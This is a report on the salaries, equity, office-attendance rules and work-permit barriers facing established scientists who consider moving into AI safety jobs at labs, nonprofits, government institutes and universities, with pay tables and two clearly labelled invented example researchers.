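# Pay, relocation and immigration barriers for senior researchers moving into AI safety

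## Who might move, and who would employ them

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through deliberate misuse or through behaviour their makers never intended. Much of the technical side goes by the name of alignment: the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control, to paraphrase the definition in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests and studies advanced AI.)

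People usually enter AI safety as junior researchers, through a fellowship and with some training in machine learning. Established researchers have a doctorate or the equivalent, roughly ten or more years of research experience and a settled post, usually in another discipline. To move into AI safety, they need a salary their household can live on, a job in a place the household can reach, and legal permission to take the job. Even someone who would be good at the work may lack any of these.

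### Why employers want senior people from other fields

In the last quarter of 2025 MATS Research, which runs a mentored fellowship for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described the main technical bottleneck as a shortage of people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, so even a well-funded organisation struggles to grow and ends up hiring only people who can set their own agenda and need little management. They also expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years and to make "research taste", the ability to pick promising problems and scope them sensibly, more important. These are impressions from interviews, not survey results, but MATS trains mostly junior people, so it had little reason to exaggerate the need for senior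 ones.

The people in such short supply are senior and also know AI safety, so that finding doesn't directly support hiring, say, a professor of topology. The professor has supervised students and chosen problems for twenty years, but in another subject, and it is unclear how much of that judgement carries over.

Some employers are recruiting on the assumption that much of a senior researcher's skill transfers from other fields. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, invited professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and senior engineers to apply by 22 November for a paid residency, with no background in machine learning required. It argues that many senior people in the field, including many of its own, began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers, and that as models improve, the scarce skill is framing a research agenda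 and judging what is worth doing. But this is a recruitment notice, and the people it cites are those for whom the switch worked, while nobody has published the failure rate.

Researchers in other disciplines also have tools that alignment researchers lack. The Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI launched in July 2025, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 of them, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to questions such as what an AI system should remember or forget about its users. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of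 model it will produce. Applications from so many countries are good evidence of interest far from the usual centres, though applying for a grant is much easier than relocating.

The field is still hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* drew on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to get in. It describes one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post and one candidate who went through eight stages over eight months. Most of these professionals came from areas such as policy, law and operations, so their experience may not match a scientist's. But the MATS interviews point to a problem that scientists share. Employers put the most weight on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked directly with the candidate. Eminent outsiders typically have no such colleague to vouch for them, and employers discount the ordinary academic references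 they have in plenty.

### Four kinds of employer

A professor can move into AI safety without changing employer, keeping a permanent post, students and the freedom to pick problems. Bergemann, Morris, Silverstein and Ganguli all work on alignment from university posts. The money for such work often comes from outside the university. UK AISI and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research, and *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, invites proposals. But universities can't provide inside access to the companies that build the leading models. According to the people MATS interviewed, nobody outside those companies can study how well a safety measure works in a production system, where it has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at everything else.

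Safety nonprofits mainly do research on AI risk. One is METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. Another is FAR.AI, which, according to its job description *Research Scientist*, tries many research directions at small scale, expands the ones that look promising, and runs a shared workspace in Berkeley for 40 people. Resolution, the newest large entrant, launched in 2026 and is unusually direct about wanting senior theorists. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, under a handful of research directors with substantial control over their own research, team culture and hiring. It does not currently plan to take on people who still need much mentoring.

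Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, has made this move. He left a tenured position in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a smaller nonprofit that works on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Such jobs are less secure than tenure. Resolution set out to raise an initial $100–150 million, and a director's freedom there lasts only as long as donors keep funding it.

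Government AI institutes offer a public mandate and, in some posts, a say over where research money goes. UK AISI's alignment team, for example, ran the Alignment Project. Such a post can also lead to work outside government. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, founded Resolution with colleagues from the alignment team. Some government jobs are open only to citizens or to people who can obtain a security clearance.

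Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. They have the models and the computing power, and they generally pay the most. MATS heard in its interviews that labs tend to use their own engineering staff to fill the jobs that turn research into working products, so an outside scientist's realistic target is a research role. Anthropic's residency lasts six weeks, three months or six months, and includes a mentor, a computing budget and time for self-study. Anthropic prefers residents to work in San Francisco but allows remote participation, especially for shorter stays. Most of its permanent research roles require a move to the city, so a scientist who cannot relocate could plausibly try the work remotely for six weeks but be unable to take most of the permanent jobs.

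Theorists have another reason to hesitate before joining a lab. Resolution's founders argue that safety research inside the labs has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and that urgent work draws people away from what they joined to do. The founders are competing for the same recruits, so their view deserves some skepticism, but both points are worth asking about in an interview.

### How many people work in the field

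*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best available count, estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one) were working in AI safety as of September 2025. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The estimated total for 2022 was 400.

The analyst listed every AI safety organisation they could find, 67 active technical ones and 49 non-technical, and made what they call an intuitive guess at each one's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published output. The list gave Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff, but one commenter put its safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current technical total might be 50 to 100 percent higher than estimated, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people.

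For established researchers, the most important omission from the count is university professors who work on safety questions but belong to no AI safety organisation. The analysis also did not sort people by seniority or original discipline, so it does not show how many scientists have already made this kind of move.

No one seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Extending the published growth rates by a year (21 percent for technical staff, about 30 percent for non-technical) gives about 1,400 people for autumn 2026. That is probably low, because the model behind those rates assigns each organisation its current headcount for every year since its founding, so it leaves out hiring by organisations that already existed. Even if the higher guesses are right, the field is tiny compared with most sciences. Sixty senior arrivals would increase the technical workforce, as the analysis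 counts it, by about a tenth.

### What a pay package contains

Base salary is the fixed yearly pay before bonuses, shares and benefits, which a household can count on for rent. Bonuses depend on results or the employer's discretion. Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares, which staff usually earn over several years and cannot always sell.

A hypothetical offer of $300,000 in base salary plus shares worth $800,000 on paper, earned in equal parts over four years, has a headline value of $500,000 a year. If the company is private and doesn't allow share sales, the household lives on $300,000 before tax, and the shares may turn out to be worth far more than their paper value or nothing. An employee who leaves after two years forfeits half the shares. Universities, nonprofits and governments have no shares to give, so comparing headline figures overstates what companies offer,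 while comparing base salaries can understate it.

Benefits are harder to price because their value depends on the family. According to an Anthropic job posting from about 2024, staff in the United States got a 4 percent match on retirement savings, 22 weeks of paid parental leave and help with relocating to the Bay Area. Staff in Britain got private health insurance that covered their dependants, a 4 percent pension match, income protection and a three-to-one company match on equity they donated to charity, for up to half of their grant. For someone who wants to give money away, the donation match could outweigh all the other benefits, though it wouldn't help with rent.

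The length of a job also matters when comparing pay. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a notice for a four-month fellowship, advertises pay equivalent to $300,000–$500,000 a year, but a fellow receives $100,000–$167,000 and then needs another job. That may be an excellent deal for someone who can take leave from a permanent post, but someone who would have to resign must weigh four months' pay against the career they would be giving up.

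### Costs that deter and rules that forbid

A pay cut discourages people from moving into AI safety, but someone with savings or a strong enough motive can accept it, and an employer can shrink it by paying more. At least three of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the switch while supporting families.

Lack of a work permit can rule out a candidate entirely. The conceptual reasoning fellowship is open to people with doctorates in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, and is advertised as remote-friendly, but applicants must already be authorised to work in the United States for the whole programme. A philosopher in Lagos without that authorisation cannot take the place, even with a strong application or an offer to work for half the pay. This barrier is partly the employer's choice, because a company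 can sometimes sponsor a foreign worker by formally backing the permit application, though few would think it worth the trouble for a four-month position.

More money reduces the barriers that deter researchers from moving, but those that prohibit a move require a change in the law, a willing sponsor, or a job in another country. An employer knows about a candidate who turned down an offer over pay, but may never hear of one who read the eligibility rules and didn't apply.

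In practice, these barriers overlap. An immigration rule that forbids a spouse to work deters the applicant because it removes the household's second income. Some employers hold in-person work tests over several days, so candidates in most of the world need a visa and time away from existing commitments before they have a job offer to consider.

### Two invented researchers

The following two people are illustrations. They are not real cases, and no data show how many researchers resemble either of them.

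The first is a mathematician in Bengaluru, an Indian citizen with a permanent professorship. The mathematician works in algebraic geometry, which singular learning theory draws on heavily, so Murfet's route from pure mathematics into alignment is an obvious model. A move abroad could disrupt the spouse's career in the city, their two children's schooling, and the care of an ageing parent who lives nearby and needs more help each year.

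The second is a neuroscientist in Munich, a German citizen with a permanent research post and no children, who studies critical periods, the windows early in life when a brain must develop an ability or suffer lasting impairment. Artificial neural networks seem to have critical periods too, and one of UK AISI's open research questions is which capabilities a model can acquire only early in training and which it can learn at any time. The neuroscientist could start work on that question immediately. The main loss in moving would be the permanent post, which would be hard to get back.

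Neither of them has worked in machine learning, and neither has a former collaborator in AI safety who could vouch for them.

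## How much universities, nonprofits, governments and frontier labs pay

The best-paying employers advertise base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 a year for senior technical work on AI safety. The European Union's AI regulator pays about a fifth of that. One nonprofit now matches the frontier labs on base salary, but the labs still offer more overall because they add shares, which are hard to value.

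Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a San Francisco posting, lists pay of $350,000 to $500,000 plus equity. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* lists $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity. METR (2026) advertises $285,548 to $503,116 for research staff in Berkeley, without equity.

Public employers pay much less. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* posting, for researchers who attack AI models' safeguards to find weaknesses, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical jobs at the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most capable models. The average scientist at a US university earned about $85,000 in 2021, in 2015 dollars, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar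 AI researchers* (2026) puts postdocs' pay at around $50,000.

| Employer | Job | Date | Yearly pay before tax | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher, San Francisco | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher, London | January 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher, San Francisco | Undated | $295,000–$500,000 | Equity, some bonuses |
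| METR | Member of technical staff, Berkeley | June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | Retirement match, no equity |
| FAR.AI (*Research Scientist*) | Research scientist, Berkeley or remote | April 2026 | $120,000–$190,000 | No equity |
| UK AISI | Research scientist or engineer, London | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Large pension contribution |
| EU AI Office (Gardhouse and colleagues) | Senior technical staff, Brussels | 2026 | $52,000–$109,000 | Very low tax |
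| US universities (Akcigit and colleagues) | All scientists, average | 2021 | About $85,000 (2015 prices) | Varies |
| US universities (Epoch AI) | Postdoc | May 2026 | About $50,000 | Varies |
| Indian public universities | Professor | Scale in force since 2016 | About $19,000–$29,000, basic pay only | Allowances worth over half of basic pay |

US prices have risen by more than a third since 2015, so the university average is roughly $115,000 in today's money. An established professor probably earns more, because such averages include junior and part-time staff.

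The Indian figures come from the national pay scale for university teachers, which sets a professor's basic pay at ₹144,200 to ₹218,200 a month. The table converts this at 90 rupees to the dollar. By 2025, an inflation allowance added more than half of basic pay, bringing the total to roughly $30,000 to $46,000 a year before housing and other allowances. For the mathematician in Bengaluru, even the bottom of FAR.AI's range would be about three or four times the household's main salary, though moving would also raise living costs and might end the spouse's income.

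The advertised ranges are for people who already have engineering skills, so they may be a poor guide to what a newcomer from another field would earn. Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and conducts every interview for the job in Python. OpenAI wants strong engineering skills. METR is hiring mainly for the team that runs its evaluations, which it describes as closer to software engineering than to research science. No posting shows where in the range an employer would place a physicist with twenty years of research experience and none in machine learning, and the physicist might not get an offer at all.

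### Nonprofit salaries against lab salaries

The safety nonprofit FAR.AI still pays far lower base salaries than frontier labs, but METR, also a nonprofit, no longer does.

In 2024 METR advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. By March 2026 the range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000, and by June it had reached the level in the table, which put the bottom of the range about 80 percent higher than two years earlier. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's range for alignment work narrowed from $280,000 to $600,000 in *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, a 2024 posting, to $350,000 to $500,000. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top labs, and the advertised ranges support this. METR also matches retirement savings up to 8 percent of salary, twice the match that Anthropic listed around 2024,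 and is open to paying "much higher" than its range for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

These changes quickly make published comparisons outdated. Gardhouse and colleagues give METR's pay range for technical jobs as $200,000 to $340,000, but METR advertised a minimum of about $286,000 in the year their article appeared.

FAR.AI pays its research scientists at most $190,000, which is $160,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range in San Francisco. Its more senior jobs pay better. FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer* offers $150,000 to $250,000, and its *Research Lead* offers $170,000 to $270,000. A research lead sets an agenda, builds a team and mentors its members, so this job is probably the closest of these to running a university laboratory. FAR.AI's *Head of Engineering (Research)* offers the most, $200,000 to $350,000, but is for a manager who will do little research. FAR.AI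 advises applicants who want equity, or who value pay above everything else, to look elsewhere. Its pay also varies with where a person lives, which matters for remote staff.

Tax filings give a broader view of nonprofit pay than a handful of job postings. US nonprofits must disclose on their annual Form 990 what they pay their officers, directors, trustees and key employees, along with their highest-paid staff earning over $100,000. Ryan Kidd gathered these disclosures from 2019 to 2023 for many organisations in AI safety and in effective altruism, the charitable movement that provided much of the field's early funding. The most common salary in 2023 was about $178,000.

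The form leaves out most people who earn under $100,000, so the average of the disclosed salaries is higher than a typical employee's pay. This omission should affect the mode less, since the mode is well above the cut-off, and Kidd thinks it has little effect on the medians either. For an established researcher, the missing junior staff are a minor problem. A bigger problem is that the disclosures mix researchers with executives, operations staff and employees of grantmakers, so the $178,000 figure doesn't measure research pay specifically. It also predates METR's increases.

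In the filings, organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent jobs. FAR.AI and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that does technical safety research, are one example. The most likely explanation is that some organisations had richer funders than others. Nonprofit pay in general is therefore a poor guide for a candidate with an offer from one, who would do better to look up that organisation's own Form 990, which is public.

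### Public pay scales

UK AISI has five technical salary levels, ranging from £65,000–£75,000 to a flat £145,000. Each salary consists of a civil service base and a "technical allowance". UK AISI's *Careers* explains that the allowance is ordinary pay, which staff receive monthly and can spend as they like.

Splitting pay into a base and an allowance reduces the pension, because UK AISI contributes a very generous 28.97 percent of the base but nothing on the allowance. At the top level the base is £74,605, so the contribution is about £21,600 a year. It would be about £42,000 if the full £145,000 counted. The level below has the same base, so promotion to the top level raises monthly pay but not the pension contribution. Salary and pension contribution at the top level total about £167,000. Anthropic's advertised minimum in London is £250,000 before any shares.

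Scientists from outside computing can be paid on the same scale. In August 2026, UK AISI advertised the post of *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* for a computational biologist to study what specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins, could enable someone to do. The role requires a strong background in machine learning and hands-on experience with such models, so a biologist who does only lab work would not qualify.

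The EU AI Office is the hardest of these employers to justify on money alone. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that recent postings offered $55,000 to $120,000, and that hires would be taxed very lightly as EU staff. The low tax makes the gap with a highly taxed salary in Munich or London smaller than the gross figures suggest, but the labs still pay far more. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff in the labs' European offices earn base salaries of $241,000 to $422,000, and that some jobs pay more than $724,000. Those estimates rest on salaries that employees reported to Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, so they are less reliable than a posting, but even if they are much too high, the labs pay at least double what the Office offers.

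EU contracts have other drawbacks for someone with a permanent post. In July, the EU AI Office (2026) offered technology specialists one-year contracts that it could extend to a maximum of six years. Pay depends on grade, which depends on years of experience. The European Environment Agency's *Contract agents* describes how another EU body grades staff in the same category. People with 5 to 17 years of experience enter at grade 14, those with more enter at grade 16, and everyone starts on the lowest step of their grade. If the AI Office follows the same practice, a scientist with 16 years of experience would start on the same pay as one with 6.

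Brussels does have a few better-paid jobs. In late 2024 the AI Office advertised a single post for a lead scientific adviser, open only to EU citizens. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2024) put the basic salary at €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or €162,000 to €180,000 a year, which an established researcher might well accept.

Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists often apply for policy work instead. Gardhouse and colleagues put policy salaries at UK AISI at $49,000 to $74,000. This is much less than UK AISI pays for technical work, where it offers the allowance to attract specialists. The EU AI Office pays its policy and legal officers in the same range as its technical staff. Policy and legal staff at the labs' European offices earn about $199,000 to $290,000.

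### What scientists gain by leaving a university

The most thorough evidence on pay after academia comes from Akcigit and colleagues, who traced the work histories of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They matched researchers listed in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications, to Census records of employment and pay. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the field in which that person had published most was artificial intelligence or a neighbouring topic. Earlier work mostly followed researchers through their publications, but people who leave universities tend to stop publishing and so disappear from that data.

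Pay for the top AI researchers has risen much faster in industry than in academia. In 2001, an AI researcher had to earn $595,000 to be in the top 1 percent in industry and $301,000 in academia. By 2021, those thresholds were $1.94 million and $392,000, and the gap between them had grown about fivefold (all figures are in 2015 dollars).

Typical salaries differ much less. Between 2011 and 2021, men working on AI averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. Industry paid men about 70 percent more than universities did, and women almost 50 percent more. These figures give very high earners less weight than ordinary averages would, because Akcigit and colleagues average the logarithms of earnings and then convert back.

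Researchers who leave universities for industry may differ from those who stay, so comparing the two groups' average pay can mislead. To better estimate the effect of leaving, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers of similar age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Both groups had been willing to change jobs, which tends to raise pay wherever people go. Three years after the move, the pay of the AI researchers who went to industry had risen 63 percent relative to the other group's.

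The corresponding figure for scientists in general was 23 percent. The 63 percent premium went to people who already had a record of publishing on AI, for whom technology companies were competing. Biologists who leave universities have historically joined a different labour market, with a much smaller premium. A philosopher or biologist who has read about AI salaries may therefore gain less from moving than they expect. The 23 percent figure pools many disciplines, and there is no separate figure for philosophy.

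Neither percentage predicts what a scientist would earn after switching into AI safety, because the scientist would be entering the AI labour market from outside. A biology professor earning $150,000 would earn about $185,000 after a 23 percent rise and about $245,000 after a 63 percent rise. If METR hired the same professor at the bottom of its pay range, the rise would be 90 percent. A research scientist job at FAR.AI could bring anything from a 20 percent cut to a rise of about 27 percent. The salary depends on which employer makes an offer, and getting any offer is the harder part for an outsider.

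The data have three other limits. They stop in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the 63 percent comes from moves between 2004 and 2018. They include vested shares and exercised options but leave out unexercised options and later gains, so they understate what industry pays. They are also mostly about younger people, so an established researcher in their fifties is not a typical case. The rise in departures came chiefly from researchers under 40 joining large, old companies. Those over 45 who left were much less likely to join the information sector and often went into health care instead.

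### What lab shares are worth

Anthropic and OpenAI don't say in their job postings how much equity they offer. Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at frontier labs earn around a million dollars a year, based on what OpenAI researchers at two grades reported to Levels.fyi. If base salaries stop at about $500,000, half or more of that million must come from shares and bonuses. Epoch AI calls its figures ballpark estimates, and they cover all researchers, not only those in safety. A newcomer may also get a smaller equity grant.

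Suppose a lab offers a scientist $400,000 a year in base salary and shares worth $2.4 million on paper, earned evenly over four years. On paper, the offer totals $1 million a year. A nonprofit offers the same scientist $400,000 a year and no shares. Both offers are invented, as are the discounts below. To compare them, the scientist has to estimate how much extra salary the shares are worth.

1. Start with vesting, the schedule on which the shares become the employee's own. Here $600,000 worth vests for each year worked. The trap is the first year, because many companies have a "cliff" and release nothing until an employee has completed twelve months. A professor who takes a year's leave and returns to the university after eleven months would get no shares at all.
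2. Next, allow for restrictions on sale. If the company is private, staff can usually sell only when it permits them to, and nobody knows when that will be. A household that would accept 20 percent less in exchange for cash now should value the year's shares at $480,000.
3. Then allow for risk. The price could fall a long way, and it would probably do so when AI companies were also cutting jobs, so the household could lose its savings and its salary together. A further discount of 30 percent leaves $336,000.
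4. Finally, take off tax. At this income in California, federal and state taxes together take something like 45 percent of each additional dollar. That leaves about $185,000 a year to spend.

The $336,000 from the third step is the right figure to compare with the nonprofit's salary, because salary is taxable too. The nonprofit would have to offer about $736,000 to match the lab, nearly 50% more than the top of METR's advertised range.

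The shares are worth $486,000 a year before tax if each discount is 10 percent, and $180,000 if the discounts are 40 and 50 percent. The two discounts overlap somewhat, since being unable to sell hurts mainly because the price might fall in the meantime. The shares might also multiply in value, so a household that can live comfortably on the base salary has reason to discount them less. Even with the larger discounts, the lab's offer is still $180,000 a year ahead. METR has therefore closed the gap in base salary, but a large gap in total pay remains.

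Before signing, candidates should ask when they will owe tax on their shares, and those moving from abroad should check this in both countries. If the scientist in the example owed tax as soon as the shares vested but could not sell any of them, the household would have to find about $270,000 in cash each year out of a $400,000 salary. If the share price then collapsed, the household would have paid tax on money it never received. Private companies often avoid this by designing grants so that no tax is due until staff can sell.

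### The offers in the news

Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). That is more than $60 million a year, over 120 times the top base salary in Anthropic's alignment posting.

Epoch AI explains such offers by the "superstar effect", an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. Small differences in ability produce enormous differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and several slightly weaker people cannot replace the best one. Epoch AI argues both conditions hold at frontier labs. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so even a slight improvement is worth a great deal. The labs have enough computing power for only a limited number of large experiments, so they badly want the person who can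 tell which ones to run. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies have not done.

An established scientist from another field knows no such secrets and has never chosen an experiment for a frontier lab, so these offers are no guide to what a professor of neuroscience could expect. Epoch AI expects that, as AI agents take over more of the work, the rewards will grow for people with deep research intuition and years of managing research. Many senior scientists would say this describes them, but the forecast is about AI researchers, and it is unclear whether intuition from another science would count.

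Sanders and Schneier also cite a model of nearly seven million papers in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers ten years in with average citations. The two groups differ in both seniority and citations, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from age. The result fits the Census evidence that companies mostly hire young people.

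### Giving up pay to publish

Many academics would accept a lower salary to keep choosing their own problems and publishing the results. The best direct evidence is an old study, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), in which the economist Scott Stern compared the offers made to the same person, using biologists who were finishing postdocs and had several job offers. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered lower salaries. Comparing salaries across different people hides this discount, because employers that allow publication also tend to attract stronger candidates, whom all employers pay more.

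Stern studied early-career biologists who were choosing between jobs unrelated to AI two decades ago. In that market, jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, but the difference may not match how much pay a tenured mathematician would give up for that freedom today.

The evidence for AI researchers is indirect. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year than comparable researchers who stayed in academia, and obtained more than six times as many patents. Yet only about 3.4 percent of academic AI researchers left for industry each year by the early 2020s, despite the large rise in pay on offer. The rest may value publishing more than the salary they turn down, but they may also be staying for tenure, their students or a partner's job, and some may have had no offer. The drop in publications is also ambiguous, since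 some researchers leave universities because they want to stop writing papers.

The trade-off between pay and publishing is smaller in AI safety than in most of industry. UK AISI lists opportunities to publish among its benefits. FAR.AI expects its research scientists to publish, but tells prospective research leads that it will judge them by whether labs and governments change what they do, and that papers are only a means to that end. Anthropic's alignment staff also contribute to research papers. None of this amounts to a professor's freedom to publish anything, so candidates who care about that freedom may want to ask each employer who can block a paper.

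Some professors avoid the choice by keeping a university post and working for a company part-time. Akcigit and colleagues found that academic AI researchers have drawn a growing share of their income from second jobs since 2017, and their data miss most consulting, so the true share is higher. Professors who spoke to Fortune for *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether companies have become less willing to agree to joint appointments. Some had seen no change, while one at New York University thought competition for talent had made them rarer.

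## Where the jobs are and how often staff must be there

In early 2026, more than two-thirds of the advertised technical research jobs in AI safety were in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and most policy jobs were in or near Washington. Most employers want staff in an office for at least part of each month. A researcher who lives elsewhere usually has to move or find one of the few employers that hire remotely.

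### Counting the jobs

80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, runs one of the field's main job boards. Someone who filtered the board's AI safety and policy roles by city, probably in 2023, found that 61 of the 112 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London and 35 were elsewhere or remote.

The board's list of employers in autumn 2026 shows 253 open roles, excluding early-career policy fellowships. Employers listed only on the US West Coast have 94 of them, including 39 at Anthropic and 28 at OpenAI. Employers with several locations, including the West Coast, have another 59. The West Coast's share is therefore roughly 37 to 60 percent, which gives no sign that the Bay Area's share has fallen since 2023. The same method gives Britain 19 to 27 percent, probably more than before.

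These figures are rough because the list assigns a region to each employer rather than each job. For example, it counts Anthropic's London jobs as West Coast jobs. It also has no numbers for METR or UK AISI.

*Jobs*, a listings page for AI safety and related causes, shows the location and experience level for each opening. Between 4 February and 6 March 2026 it added 29 full-time posts in technical safety research and 15 in AI policy.

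| Jobs counted | Date | Total | Bay Area | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours board | Probably 2023 | 112 | 61 (54%) | 16 (14%) |
| Open roles by employer, 80,000 Hours | Autumn 2026 | 253 | 94–153 (37–60%), whole West Coast | 49–68 (19–27%), whole UK |
| Technical research adverts, *Jobs* | February–March 2026 | 29 | 12 (41%) | 9 (31%) |
| Policy adverts, *Jobs* | February–March 2026 | 15 | 5 (33%) | 3 (20%) |

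One of the technical posts was open in both cities, which leaves nine elsewhere. Three were at German universities, and Montreal, Boston and Tel Aviv had one each. The other three allowed remote work, but two of those only from within the United States. The mathematician in Bengaluru could have taken one of the 29 jobs without moving, a research post at Epoch AI. The neuroscientist in Munich had three options in Germany, but they were a doctoral position, a postdoc and a research assistantship, none of which would suit someone who already has a permanent post.

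Nine of the 15 policy adverts named Washington as a possible location. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the subject, says that people who work on US policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and that people who work on EU policy probably need to be in Brussels. Besides the rules on citizenship and clearance, some public posts require a degree in law or policy. A political scientist from abroad may therefore have even fewer options than a physicist.

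### Why senior jobs are hard to count

Four of the 15 policy adverts were explicitly aimed at people with ten or more years of experience, but only one of the 29 technical adverts was. That advert was for a research lead at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank.

Employers probably want more senior scientists than this suggests. Most of the jobs in 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) were also for people with one to nine years of experience. But employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, and 80,000 Hours suspects that employers seldom advertise such jobs.

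AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It covered 69 open roles, taken from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations in June 2026, and found that 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. However, those titles include chief of staff and director, and only 11 of the 69 adverts gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. A "senior" title in this field can be quite junior by academic standards. METR's advert for a senior machine-learning researcher was aimed at people with five to nine years of experience, and Apple's for a "staff" researcher at people with one to four.

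Leadership jobs are a poor alternative to research posts for someone who wants to keep doing science. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) examined three years of adverts from the 80,000 Hours job board. Only 8.6 percent of the 349 leadership roles called for research as a main skill, while more than half called for management. Zurek expects senior posts to be heavily underrepresented in the adverts, because many organisations fill them in closed hiring rounds.

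The number of adverts also doesn't match the number of jobs, because some employers post the same vacancy repeatedly and others use one advert to hire several people. In 2026 METR merged its adverts for research engineers, research scientists and leaders of research streams into one, so its advert count would have fallen even if it wanted just as many researchers.

Unadvertised jobs are probably even more concentrated in the hubs, since they tend to go to people the employer already knows. An established researcher will probably do better by writing directly to a research director than by watching job boards.

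### How often staff must be in the office

Anthropic expects all staff to spend at least 25 percent of their time in one of its offices, and some roles require more. For its alignment job in San Francisco, it prefers people who live in the Bay Area. A researcher in Seattle could in principle meet the 25 percent minimum by flying in for about one week a month, but one in Bengaluru would have a far longer commute and would also need permission to work.

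METR appears to be stricter about in-person work. In March 2026 it advertised an infrastructure engineering job as on-site in Berkeley. In a 2023 notice, METR said it "fairly strongly" preferred technical staff to work in person, but it let them work from home some days and called remote work "not a complete dealbreaker". The 80,000 Hours list still marks METR as open to remote staff worldwide, so candidates may want to check with METR.

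UK AISI's rules vary by post. Its computational biologist must live in Britain, work at least nine days a fortnight and spend at least three days a week in the London office. That leaves at most one working day a fortnight for other work, which is too little for most part-time university posts. In general, UK AISI offers desks in government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford and Bristol, and allows occasional remote work from abroad.

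Google DeepMind does most of its safety hiring in London. Its parent company introduced a three-day office week for most staff in 2022, but teams can differ, so this is worth asking about at the first interview.

Smaller organisations vary widely in how much office attendance they require. The Center for AI Safety's *Senior Research Scientist* (2026) is an on-site job in San Francisco. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, asks for only four office days a month for one post, but that post lasts a year and pays about £45,500 to £51,200. For a recruiting job in 2026, 80,000 Hours preferred people in London, the Bay Area or Washington but would take anyone whose working day overlapped with the British or American one by a few hours. FAR.AI hires some researchers remotely.

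Requiring one day a week in the office instead of five makes a large difference to someone who already lives nearby, but it hardly matters to someone on another continent, who would usually have to move their household and get a work permit to attend even four days a month.

### Applying from another continent

When hiring, METR usually uses some or all of the following: a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days.

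The mathematician in Bengaluru could do METR's take-home tests remotely, and METR pays for them where visa and other rules allow. The coding screen may be the main obstacle, since a geometer who has never written much software could fail it before location comes up.

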